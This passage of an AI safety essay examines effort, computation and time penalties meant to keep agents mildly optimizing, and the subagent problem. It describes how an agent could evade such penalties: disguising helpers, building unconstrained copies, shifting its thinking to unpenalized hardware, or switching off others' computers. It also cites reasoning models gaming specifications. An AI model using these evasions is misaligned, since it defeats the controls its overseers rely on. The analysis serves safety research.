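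Later work has made the idea of a target range more practical. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for a range of expected results, adjusts the range as it goes to fit what each action can achieve, and mixes its chosen action with another that pulls the result in the opposite direction. This way, an agent that starts as a kind of satisficer can come to avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. So an agent that drifts away from satisficing doesn't always drift towards maximizing, at least when the designer fixes the algorithm that governs the drift.

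### Is building a maximizer really easy?

All of this assumes that building or becoming a maximizer takes little work, which is true for the agents of decision theory. Such an agent has a list of options, an expected utility for each, and a rule for choosing. Somebody could change the rule from "take any option above 0.95" to "take the highest" by editing one line.

A neural network has no such line. Its goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet identify them reliably. Making an exact copy is easy because it only requires copying those numbers, but the copy has whatever restraint the original had. Making an equally capable system without that restraint would probably take further training, which can change other things as well.

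Building a language model from scratch has become easy, up to a point. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. The AI did so after a single prompt with no real detail, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them with some success. The small model was far less capable than the AI that built it, because scale matters a great deal in language models and an ordinary user's account comes with little computing power. Conitzer himself only had to write a sentence or two, but building a strong helper would take far more computing power or better algorithms.

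The builder would also need the helper to pursue the right goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI that creates other AIs faces much the same alignment problem as people do. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger AI and tells it to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on.

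Giving the new AI the maker's own goal may not help. If that goal is "paperclips that *I* make", copying it creates a rival, because "I" now refers to the new AI. Even if both systems share one scoring function, they may learn slightly different goals. In Salib's example, one AI learns to value bending metal into paperclips, because training rewarded that, and its successor learns to value casting them. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests, in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting useless keys before opening the last chest.

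Salib also considers safer routes to self-improvement. A crowd of exact copies might share one goal, but if that goal refers to the AI itself, the copies become competitors, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Faster hardware carries less risk, but it might require building a semiconductor factory, which would take a lot of effort. Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment, so a pause in self-improvement is likely.

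The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model, a paperclip AI starts with no power to seize resources and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specializes in accumulating power. But the second AI would use everything it seized to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip AI leaves it off. The result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI built for that purpose. Salib calls these assumptions debatable, and his own argument avoids them.

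It is unclear how far this caution would go. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI of roughly human ability needn't align a vastly smarter system in one step, because it could start with a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. An AI might also misjudge the risk. A theoretical analysis, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), concludes that self-modification can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially if the agent optimizes imperfectly, but not if its only limitation is incomplete knowledge.

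The larger difficulty is that Salib's and Gans's builders try to make as many paperclips as possible, so everything the helper does afterwards matters to them, because any steel used for something else is a loss. An agent that only has to make 1,000 paperclips needs much less from its helper. If the helper makes the first thousand and then covers the country in paperclips, or melts down the agent that built it, the agent's U is still 1. The modest goal that was supposed to make the agent safe therefore also makes its alignment problem easier, because the helper only has to make the first thousand paperclips in pursuit of its own goal, and doesn't have to share the agent's goal or stop afterwards.

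### How the effort penalty changes the comparison

The agent still has to put effort into making a helper that works. Suppose an agent has to put a large archive in order, with U equal to 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. It can do the work itself, which takes 400 units of effort and succeeds with probability 0.97. It can hastily build a helper with 50 units of effort, and the helper then has a 0.80 chance of finishing the job. Another 100 units spent on training and testing the helper raises that chance to 0.96. These numbers are invented, and the effort figures include only the agent's own effort.

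| Price of effort (λ) | Does the work itself | Hasty helper | Tested helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.800 | 0.960 |
| 0.0005 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.885 |
| 0.001 | 0.570 | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.700 | 0.660 |

With no penalty, the agent does the work itself. When λ exceeds 0.00004, it builds and tests a helper, and above 0.0016 it skips the testing, because testing also counts as effort. Adding a target of a 0.95 chance of success would help a little, because the agent would then reject the untested helper. But it would test only whether the helper puts the archive in order, because U doesn't reward checking what the helper does next.

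If alignment is as hard as Salib thinks, a hasty helper might work only one time in ten, and making it reliable might take 500 units instead of 100. In that case, the agent does the work itself at every λ low enough for the job to be worth doing, and the penalty never leads it to build a helper. This may be the normal case for small errands, since people don't design a new mind for a task like filling one cauldron.

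It is less likely to hold for large jobs. Ten such archives would take 4,000 units by hand, while a reliable helper might handle all ten for the same 550 units of the agent's effort.

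## Can a charge on thinking stop the agent from finding the extreme plan?

An agent can't start a self-copier or build a maximizer until it has thought of doing so. Thinking takes computation, so a penalty on computation also discourages the agent from looking for ways around the penalty. Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* uses this idea in what is probably the best defense of effort penalties. She accepts that any penalty on thinking that people could write down would have loopholes, and that plans exploiting them would score extremely well. She hopes the agent will usually settle for an ordinary plan and stop looking before it finds one of these.

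"Embedded" means the agent's thinking is part of the world it acts on, for example as a process running on a chip. So the agent's goal can refer to that process, just as it can refer to a cauldron.

### When to stop looking

Kinniment compares the agent to someone playing a slot machine that prints a ticket each time the player pays. Each ticket has a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. For the agent, a ticket is a plan, the number is how well the plan would do the task, and the ticket price, c, is the penalty for the thinking needed to examine one more plan.

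Suppose the best plan so far scores b. A new plan beats it with probability 1 − b. When it does, its score lies on average halfway between b and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − b)/2. The expected gain from examining one more plan is therefore

(1 − b) × (1 − b)/2 = (1 − b)²/2

The agent should stop once this gain is smaller than c, which happens when

b > 1 − √(2c)

The agent only has to look one plan ahead. Because its best score never falls, the gain from another plan never rises, so if one more plan isn't worth examining, neither are ten more. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, derives the same threshold for someone selling a house who receives random offers and pays c for each. The rule is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer.

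If c is 0.02, then √(2c) is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. One plan in five scores above 0.8, so the agent examines about five plans on average. If c is 0.00005, the threshold is 0.99 and the agent examines about 100. If c is above 0.5, even the first plan isn't worth examining, so the agent takes its default action.

This agent is still a maximizer, although it behaves like a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8. It stops at 0.8 because stopping there gives it the highest expected score once the penalty is included.

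### How often the agent picks an extreme plan

Now suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is extreme and that all the extreme plans score above 0.99. About 200 plans in 1,000 score above 0.8, so an agent that takes the first plan above 0.8 has a 1 in 200 chance of taking an extreme one. About 10 in 1,000 score above 0.99, so an agent with that threshold has a 1 in 10 chance.

| Penalty per plan examined (c) | Threshold | Plans examined, on average | Average score of the chosen plan | Chance that it is extreme |
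|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.125% |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 10% |

In this example, raising the penalty c from 0.00005 to 0.02 makes an extreme choice 20 times less likely and lowers the average quality of the chosen plan by less than a tenth. The agent behaves much like a quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the best fraction of actions. Here that fraction is √(2c).

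The chance that the agent chooses an extreme plan is 0.001/√(2c), where c is the penalty, so halving that chance requires quadrupling the penalty. Even a large penalty can't bring the chance below 0.1%, the share of extreme plans among all plans, unless the agent examines no plans at all.

Some evidence from current agents fits the idea that less thinking leads to more modest plans. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents on improving the procedures that train AI models. At the lowest reasoning effort, 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, and the rest adjusted things like budgets and logging. At the highest effort, 64% changed the algorithm, and the median cost of exploring a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. The testers wanted these bolder plans, so they weren't extreme in the sense that matters here. Thinking less also made agents less reliable, with 12 of the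 19 zero scores coming from the two lowest effort levels.

### Do plans arrive in random order?

The figures of 0.5% and 10% assume that extreme plans are scattered evenly among the others, so the agent is no more likely to find one early than late. This is roughly true in the setting that *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) studies. A program generates many answers to the same prompt with a language model, scores them with a second model, and keeps the best. Each answer is an independent draw, so the best one is as likely to come first as fiftieth. With a version of the same stopping rule, the program matched the quality of a fixed-size search while generating 15–35% fewer answers.

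The researchers wanted to save computation, but they still set their benchmark at the 99th percentile of the model's answers. Their program also had to learn how good the answers could get. It stopped only when its best answer beat an optimistic estimate of the threshold, so it tended to search for longer than a fully informed program would. An agent that is unsure how good its plans could be might also search for longer.

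An agent that plans for itself can also choose what to consider first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for such a search. He imagined closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and range of possible rewards. If all the boxes are alike, his solution reduces to the rule that Kinniment uses. If they differ, the searcher should, other things being equal, open the riskier ones first, because a very high reward ends the search early.

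In his example, a firm can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. The firm does slightly better by developing omega first, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for alpha first, even though alpha looks better by every ordinary standard.

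The same logic can lead the agent to examine an extreme plan first. Suppose that c is 0.02 and the agent can start by examining a design for a self-copier. The design has a 15% chance of working, and it scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Weitzman's formula ranks this option at 1 − 0.02/0.15, or about 0.87, and an ordinary plan at 0.8. The agent therefore examines the self-copier first, although its average score is only 0.15, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary plan. The chance that the agent starts a self-copier is now 15% instead of 0.5%. A higher penalty would help in this case, since the agent would begin with ordinary plans once c passed 0.045.

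Weitzman's searcher knows the odds for every box, which a real agent wouldn't. But a real agent could still find an extreme plan first if the plan is simple to state, as a satisficer could.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of various things, such as hours of television in a day, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, that number was on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence that the model's first answers lean toward the ideal, because many of the numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night.

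A second experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing, gave the model 100 people's glubbing hours with a grade for each, and again asked for the first number that came to mind. The answers shifted towards the hours the prompt presented as good. If an agent's first ideas are similarly biased towards high scores, extreme plans that score above 0.99 would turn up early. But GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal number of lies in a week, so a bias towards the ideal might also steer a model away from plans that people would condemn.

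*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a more direct test. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something that the user or developer didn't intend. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model could invent a summary of a missing article because the automatic check covered only the format. The paper compares six models released in 2025 at low and high reasoning effort. All six gamed their tasks more at high effort, as we would expect from Kinniment's argument, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

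But two Claude models could also work without reasoning, and without it they gamed their tasks at least as often as at high effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had suggested beforehand that if exploits are "instinctual", more reasoning could make a model reconsider them. A penalty on thinking would not prevent such an exploit, and it could discourage the reasoning that would have led the model to reject it.

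The share of extreme plans matters as much as their order. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and may be far too low for very hard tasks. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from 2023, considers drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all those that would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing a way to run fast emulations of whole human brains. According to the essay, carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because success requires dangerous capabilities and is more likely if the plan also gathers resources and removes threats. If nine in ten of the plans that pass the threshold are extreme, the agent will pick an extreme one nine times in ten, however early it stops searching.

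The essay offers an argument but no measurements. A language model's ideas also come largely from human writing, although MIRI expects powerful systems to produce plans that are more like random plans than human ones. The low figure seems reasonable for small errands, since most ways anyone would think of to fill a cauldron are harmless.

### Escapes add up

Suppose the extreme plans are the ones that evade the penalty, for instance by moving the agent's thinking to a computer the penalty doesn't cover. The penalty still applies to the agent's first decision, so the agent settles on a plan early. But if it ever happens to choose one of these extreme plans, c drops to zero, and the agent is an ordinary maximizer from the next decision on.

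Kinniment points out that if the chance of escape is the same at every decision, the agent is practically certain to escape eventually. With a risk of 0.5% per decision, the chance of at least one escape in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Raising the penalty can't fix this in the paperclip example, because even an agent that always took the first plan it examined would run a risk of 0.1% per decision, or about 9.5% over 100 decisions. Kinniment concludes that the agent would need a very low chance of escape per decision, a limited number of decisions, or some additional technique to keep it mild.

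Escaping part of the penalty can make further escapes more likely. Suppose the agent avoids three quarters of the penalty, so that c falls from 0.02 to 0.005. It now examines ten plans per decision instead of five, and its risk of picking an extreme plan doubles to 1%. If it cuts the remaining penalty by three quarters three more times, the risk rises to 8%. Kinniment warns that this could cause sudden changes in behavior that are hard to predict, for example when a designer adjusts the strength of the penalty or when the agent revises its estimate of how rewarding its options are.

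The penalty might also limit the number of decisions. Kinniment describes an agent that has a set time to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and may go back to check its answers. Once it is confident in them, the penalty for further computation outweighs the benefit, and it may do best to switch itself off. If it did so after ten decisions, a risk of 0.5% per decision would total only about 5%.

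### Thinking and doing

So far the penalty has applied only to the search for a plan. Kinniment doubts that designers could separate the computation used to find a plan from the computation used to carry it out, and expects a real penalty to cover both. Penalties in use today do. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common training reward that gives a correct answer 1 point minus a small amount for each token, and an incorrect answer nothing. Every token the model writes counts, whether it is working something out or stating the result. Simply adding such a penalty often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

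A penalty on all computation affects both how long the agent searches and which plans look best. Kinniment expects it to favor simple, fast plans. She doesn't think that is necessarily bad, but it means a designer can't adjust the agent's mildness without also changing its preferences among plans. As one remedy, she suggests building systems in which every plan takes about the same computation to carry out.

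The side effect can be serious when extreme plans leave the work to something else, such as other machines. Suppose carrying out an ordinary plan now lowers its score by 0.2, while an extreme plan loses nothing. The best ordinary plans then score 0.8, and extreme ones still score above 0.99. With c at 0.02, searching for an extreme plan isn't worthwhile, and the chance of choosing one stays at about 0.5%. With c at 0.00005, the agent should keep looking until it finds one, because considering about 1,000 plans brings a total penalty of 0.05 and a gain of at least 0.19. The chance of an extreme choice rises from 10% to 100%.

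### Unconstrained copies and self-modification

A commenter on Kinniment's post asked whether an agent that worked out how to build a copy of itself without the constraint on thinking would do so, since it wants only its own thinking to be efficient and doesn't care how its "children" think. The commenter thought that designers might be able to make the agent care about how its copies think too, but that this seemed hard and might limit what the agent could do.

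Kinniment replied that the post was meant to deal with this kind of problem. She had chosen computing power as an example of a poor measure, and building an unconstrained copy is one of the evasive plans that a mildly optimizing agent might never get around to choosing. This answers the commenter only if such plans are rare and the agent doesn't think of them early. But the commenter, who said they had skimmed the post, described the idea in one sentence, and a capable agent could presumably come up with it as easily.

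Kinniment also suggested that the agent might be stable under self-modification, meaning that it wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions. Armstrong argued that a satisficer could choose to turn itself into a maximizer. Kinniment's agent is already a maximizer, and it searches mildly because searching harder would lower its expected score. For the same reason, it wouldn't rewrite itself to search harder.

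That argument holds in Kinniment's mathematical model, where the penalty measures all of the agent's thinking perfectly. If the penalty misses some of the thinking, the agent can gain by shifting more of its thinking to where it isn't penalized, without changing its goal. Kinniment didn't expect a straightforward version of the proposal to keep real agents mild, though she was weakly to moderately positive about the general direction.

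## Can the charge include what the agent's creations do?

The obvious repair for a penalty that misses delegated work is to bill the agent for the effort of everything it sets going. Designers would then have to decide what belongs on the bill, and there are three fairly natural rules:

- The own-effort rule counts only the effort the agent itself spends.
- The subagent rule adds the effort of every subagent the designers can identify. A subagent is a system that the agent builds, starts or directs and that then acts toward some goal.
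- The whole-world rule sets C = W(plan) − W(null action), where W is all the effort that anyone or anything spends. The agent pays for whatever effort wouldn't have occurred if it had done nothing.

Designers use the own-effort rule today because it is easy to apply. Lamb and colleagues measured token use by the length of the model's own output, and its use of other software by the number of calls. A call that started a day's work elsewhere would have counted the same as one that looked up a date.

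The effort left out of the charge can be most of the total. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) models a program that delegates to an AI agent, and distinguishes the tokens that pass between them from those the agent uses internally. Two requests of similar length can use very different numbers of tokens internally, because one may lead to a short lookup and the other to a long search. The program can't see this difference, which may show up only in the provider's bill.

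### Four actions under each rule

The table shows what an agent would pay for under each rule.

| Action | Own-effort rule | Subagent rule | Whole-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a thermostat | The installation | The installation, plus a trickle if a thermostat is a subagent | The installation and the trickle, minus the effort people save by not adjusting the heating |
| Hiring a firm | Placing the order | Placing the order, plus the firm's work if a firm is a subagent | Placing the order, plus any work the firm's staff wouldn't otherwise have done |
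| Starting a program that runs forever | A few keystrokes | A few keystrokes, or an unlimited amount if the program is a subagent | An unlimited amount |
| Publishing an idea that people spend decades developing | Working it out and writing it up | The same, unless the readers are subagents | The same, plus decades of thinking, minus whatever those people would have thought about instead |

Starting the endless program gets the smallest penalty of the four options under the own-effort rule, or close to it. The whole-world rule handles that program well but gives an odd result for the firm. If the firm's staff are busy and drop another client's job to take this one, the world's total effort hardly changes, so the agent is penalized very little for using their work.

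In the table, only the subagent rule's column contains an "if". The rule works when it is clear whether those conditions hold. For example, the agent could sort the archive itself for 400 units of effort, or spend 150 units building a tested helper that then uses 300 units of its own. Counting the helper's effort, delegating takes 450 units and is slightly less likely to succeed, so the agent does the work itself at every λ low enough for the job to be worth doing.

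But suppose the agent can use another 20 units to build the helper in a form that the designers' definition doesn't cover. The charge then counts only 170 units for delegating, and the agent prefers to delegate once λ exceeds about 0.00004.

Designers must also choose how to add up the effort of the helpers they do identify. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) studies a research agent that sends out helpers in parallel, and reports a step count in which only the longest branch of helper work matters. By that count, a hundred helpers working 20 steps each add no more than one helper working 20 steps. The paper uses the count, alongside total tokens, to judge efficiency, not as a penalty. As a penalty, it would resemble a charge for elapsed time, which an agent can't escape by delegating, but it wouldn't limit the number of helpers.

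### What is a subagent?

Anthropic's spending cap can cover subagents because the same software starts them. That kind of cap would miss a helper that the agent ran on a computer rented elsewhere. A general rule needs a general definition of a subagent, and nobody has one. In his 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong called this problem "the core failure of many ideas for AI control".

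His follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), explains why a rough definition of a subagent isn't enough. An agent that gains by building subagents will exploit any gap in the definition by building one that the definition doesn't cover. Suppose designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the agent have little influence on the world if it stops working. The agent then has a reason to build powerful helpers that undo their earlier influence if anyone destroys the agent.

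Armstrong tried defining subagents by how much information they process. In his example, a paperclip is hidden behind one of a hundred doors, and an agent that is about to fall asleep will get it if the agent's robot opens the right door. A loudspeaker will announce the right door once the agent is asleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time and one that listens succeeds every time, and this difference shows that the listening robot processes information.

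Armstrong then added a guard to the example. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to talk its way past. Each takes more information processing than the last, which suggests grading helpers by how much they do. Unfortunately, the robot with the bomb would get the lowest grade. Armstrong thought the approach would probably fail without some further idea.

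His best-known illustration of the difficulty is in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). An agent in a small grid world builds a robot and sends it in a straight line past a button. The robot's program doesn't let it turn south to press the button, just as a rolling boulder's momentum doesn't let the boulder turn. The laws of physics determine both paths. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn, and the same problem arises if we hold the agent responsible for what the robot could have done.

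If the subagent rule counts the robot because the agent set it moving towards a target, it should also count a boulder that the agent aims at a target. But if the rule doesn't count boulders, the agent can avoid the penalty by building robots that behave like boulders.

Helpers that take orders are easier to include in the charge. As Armstrong pointed out, if the agent fully controls a robot, the robot's actions are really the agent's own. A designer could therefore make the charge cover everything the agent controls. But the agent would then have a reason to build helpers and give up control of them, and uncontrolled helpers are probably the worst kind.

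### Borrowing a definition of "agent"

Perhaps designers could borrow a definition of an agent from research on agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one of the most precise, which is roughly that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

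An installed thermostat isn't an agent by this test. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on operating it as before. The thermostat *together with* the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, for most AI systems trained by trial and error, the training process counts as an agent, but the finished system generally doesn't, because it has stopped learning.

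Under the subagent rule, then, the agent would be penalized for a hired firm's work but could often avoid a penalty for the work of a helper that it had trained and then frozen. If the rule also considered how a system was created, it would cover the frozen helper, but it would cover a thermostat too. This may be right for studying where goals come from, which is what Kenton and colleagues had in mind, but it doesn't give a usable list of which systems' work to count.

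In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose that a system is an agent only if its own activity changes its rules for transforming information. They do not claim that this condition is sufficient. A thermostat does not meet it, and neither would a self-copying machine with a fixed program, however much it affected the planet.

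Others doubt that agency is an objective fact about a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, which causes the observer considers, and what the observer accepts as a goal and as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having that temperature as its goal. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. Either way, designers of an effort penalty must define which creations count as agents, and the agent can build something that falls outside the definition.

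Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) tries to avoid the question. He wrote that agents are easy to hide, perhaps in the workings of the internet, but that a superintelligent one has a conspicuous effect on the future. He therefore proposed taking a snapshot of the world just after the agent is switched on and asking which part would be the most valuable to know about or to change. If the method picks out something that isn't an agent, that thing must still be very important. A commenter replied that this defines powerful things rather than agents, which seems right, and also seems like an advantage. But designers who could find everything with a large influence on the future could penalize that influence directly, and wouldn't need an effort penalty.

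A designer could also err on the side of counting too many things as subagents. Counting thermostats does no harm, because they add so little effort to the total. Counting everything gives the whole-world rule, which doesn't need a definition of a subagent.

### Counting everything

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment noted that it would be hard to penalize an agent for the thinking of its delegates and successors without also penalizing it for all future human thinking. Subtracting the null action excludes the thinking that people would have done anyway, but not the thinking that the agent makes possible. If an agent's cancer cure gives a million patients ten more years each, the whole-world rule counts ten million more years of human thought against the agent. A λ high enough to deter the agent from building a helper would probably also deter it from curing those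 patients.

Exempting what people do from the charge is also risky, as Alex Turner explains in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post about penalties on side effects. The agent could then get people to cause the side effects for it. But if it is charged for everything people do in response to it, it has a reason to stop them from doing things. Turner could see no way to distinguish, without making value judgments, between forcing somebody at gunpoint to break a vase and doing something after which the person decides to break one. The firm and the published idea are milder examples of the same difficulty. People do the work in both cases, but most of us would want to charge the agent for the firm's work and not for decades of research by the idea's readers.

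The whole-world rule can also reward sabotage. Suppose the agent and its helper use 450 units on the archive, and the agent also switches off, with negligible effort, other people's computers that would have used 1,000 units. C is then −550. At λ = 0.001, this adds 0.55 to the agent's score, more than half of what the archive is worth.

The simplest remedy is to ignore negative amounts by replacing C with max(C, 0). That removes the bonus, but the agent still gains by switching off enough computers to bring C from 450 down to zero. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter rule. Its penalty measures how much harder the agent has made each situation to reach, counts zero for any that became easier, and then averages the results. If designers did the same for each computer and each person, a reduction in one place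 couldn't cancel work in another.

Separate accounts have their own drawback. Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, another Arbital article, observes that in a chaotic system like the weather, tiny causes soon have large effects. Almost anything the agent does will eventually change who is working when, leaving many computers busier than they would have been and many less busy. If only the increases count, every action except the null action carries an enormous penalty of about the same size, so the penalty doesn't affect which of them the agent picks.

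Designers could charge an agent only for increases it can foresee, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about the equivalent rule for side effects. That rule might let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

The null action can also be a misleading baseline. *Low impact* describes a problem that Armstrong noticed, in which two AIs share a job and either will do all of it if the other does nothing. If the job takes 400 units, the world uses 400 units whether or not either one of them takes part, so each AI's penalty is zero. An agent without such a partner might be able to build one.

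Some of the worst processes involve no thinking. If C measures computation, a forest fire or a potato blight adds nothing to it, though the fire would at least count if C measured energy. The self-copying nanomachines that an AI uses to paint cars pink in *Low impact* might need hardly any computation. A process that killed people or wrecked computers would *reduce* the world's computation, so the whole-world rule would reward it if negative amounts counted and wouldn't penalize it if they didn't.

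### Helpers as part of the body

Tyler proposed giving the machine a good sense of its own identity so that it wouldn't leave helpers running when its owner switched it off. It should count the helpers it makes as "somatic tissue", meaning part of its own body, and make sure that they are switched off too. It should also keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop, but not switch them off.

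Tyler was writing about off-switches, but an effort penalty could use the same idea. If a helper is part of the agent's body, its effort counts as the agent's own, so the own-effort rule covers it. This is attractive because a capable agent would be much better than its designers at keeping track of what it had built. Tyler's distinction also suggests a sensible way to treat the firm, as an outsider whose work on this job counts toward the penalty but whose other work doesn't.

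However, the agent would have to want to give an honest account, and a penalty gives it an incentive to be dishonest. Tyler claimed only that a good sense of identity would partly solve the problem. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong considered copying whatever gave humans their sense of identity, such as having one body and no easy way to duplicate it. He doubted that an agent would keep that sense of identity once it no longer had those limits, or that having one would stop it from creating subagents.

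In Arbital's article on mild optimization, Yudkowsky proposes judging the agent by what kind of system it builds. Building a second AI could potentially count as mild if that AI is as mild as the first is required to be. It shouldn't count as mild if the second AI optimizes hard, even if building it takes very little effort. He wanted the same test to apply to any optimizing process that the agent deliberately creates, in the world or within its own thinking.

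This gets several of the hard cases right. The agent could use an ordinary helper without being charged for all the helper's work, and could publish an idea without being charged for what its readers think. But it couldn't avoid the charge for creating an unrestrained maximizer just because writing the code took little effort. The thermostat is still a difficult case, because Yudkowsky's worry about added optimization extended even to devices that simple.

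Mild helpers can also combine into a system that optimizes hard. Suppose each helper picks a plan at random from the best 10% of plans. If the agent builds a hundred helpers and carries out the best plan they propose, that plan will on average be in about the top 0.1%. The test would therefore have to cover the agent and its helpers as one system and measure how hard that system optimizes, regardless of how much effort it uses.

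## Would charging for time or energy close the gap?

If an agent leaves its job to a helper, a firm or a boulder, the job still takes time, so designers can penalize that time without deciding which of those things is a subagent. In 2019 Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed an effort penalty that makes use of this.

### Linsefors's time penalty

The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

where T is a length of physical time, counted from the moment the agent starts optimizing, and U(T) depends only on the state of the world at T. The agent chooses T along with the rest of its plan, so it can weigh a widget by Friday against a slightly more certain widget in March. U has to be bounded, so that further checking eventually adds less than another day takes away.

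Linsefors thought that designers have to get an AI's goal exactly right unless they can restrain its optimization, in which case *almost* exactly right is enough. An impact penalty would be one such restraint, but she saw little hope of writing a good one. If it relies on the AI's understanding of human values, it adds no safety when that understanding is wrong. If it doesn't, it has to account for far too many ways the world can change. Time, by contrast, is neutral between values and has only one dimension. She wanted to measure it with a physical clock instead of counting computing operations, because a clock covers both thinking and acting and keeps running when the agent delegates.

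A fixed deadline would be simpler, but designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being useful. Letting the agent choose the deadline T solves that problem. The usual limit on effort then becomes a limit on duration, which is 100 days if utility U ranges from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per day.

Measuring effort in hours does remove the advantage of disguising the helper. In the archive example, delegating takes 450 hours (150 to build the helper and 300 for its work), whatever the helper is made of, so the agent spends 400 hours sorting the archive itself. But an agent that has built one helper can copy it. With a hundred copies, the work would take three hours and delegating would take 153 hours in total, far less than 400. The time saved is even greater with self-copying machines. If their number doubles every day, going from a thousand machines to a million takes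 only ten more days.

### The widget in a hurry

One commenter doubted that an AI working as fast as possible is safe in any meaningful sense. Suppose U is 1 if a widget exists and 0 if it doesn't, and ordering the parts normally takes a few weeks. The AI could get the widget sooner by seizing nuclear weapons and threatening the world, because everyone at the widget factory would then work nonstop until they died. Releasing self-copying nanomachines might be even faster. The AI would have no reason to make them non-toxic or ensure that they stop once the widget exists.

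The wiki entry *Impact Regularization* gives a more everyday example, in which a robot gets less reward the longer it takes to cross a room, so it sprints to the other side and makes a huge mess on the way.

A designer who sets λ low enough to keep the agent from rushing also lets it take far too long. Suppose ordering parts takes 21 days and works with probability 0.98, while the nanomachines take 2 days and work with probability 0.95. The agent orders parts only if λ is below 0.03/19, or about 0.0016 per day. At that value, the ceiling on T is about 630 days, so the agent is free to spend that long on a three-week errand. It will also add a week of checks to gain 1.1 percentage points of certainty.

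Another commenter asked how anyone would set λ safely, and pointed out that the agent still looks for the single best combination of plan and T. Thinking takes time, so the penalty discourages it, but only a little because computers think quickly. If the agent examines a million plans per second and the penalty is 0.01 per day, each plan adds only about 10⁻¹³ to the penalty. By Kinniment's stopping rule, the agent should then keep searching until it finds a plan in roughly the top one in two million, which would take about two seconds.

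### After the time is up

Linsefors worried about what the agent would do after T, because a powerful optimizer with no goal is hard to predict. If its designers had accidentally left it some tiny incentive, it might pursue that incentive forever.

The agent might also be unsure whether T had arrived. Only the possibility that time remained would matter to its score, so an agent that was 99.9% sure its time was up would act entirely on the 0.1% chance that it wasn't. She expected the agent's behavior to become crazier as that chance shrank.

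She therefore added a term for being switched off:

U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off at time T)

Linsefors knew of no good objective definition of "off". One commenter said the term was easy to define if one ignores subagents and treats the AI as separate from the world, since "off" then means that the AI produces no further output. Linsefors wanted to include subagents, so she relied on human judgment. In her definition, the AI counts as off if a person at the start, shown the world as it would be at time T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors were off.

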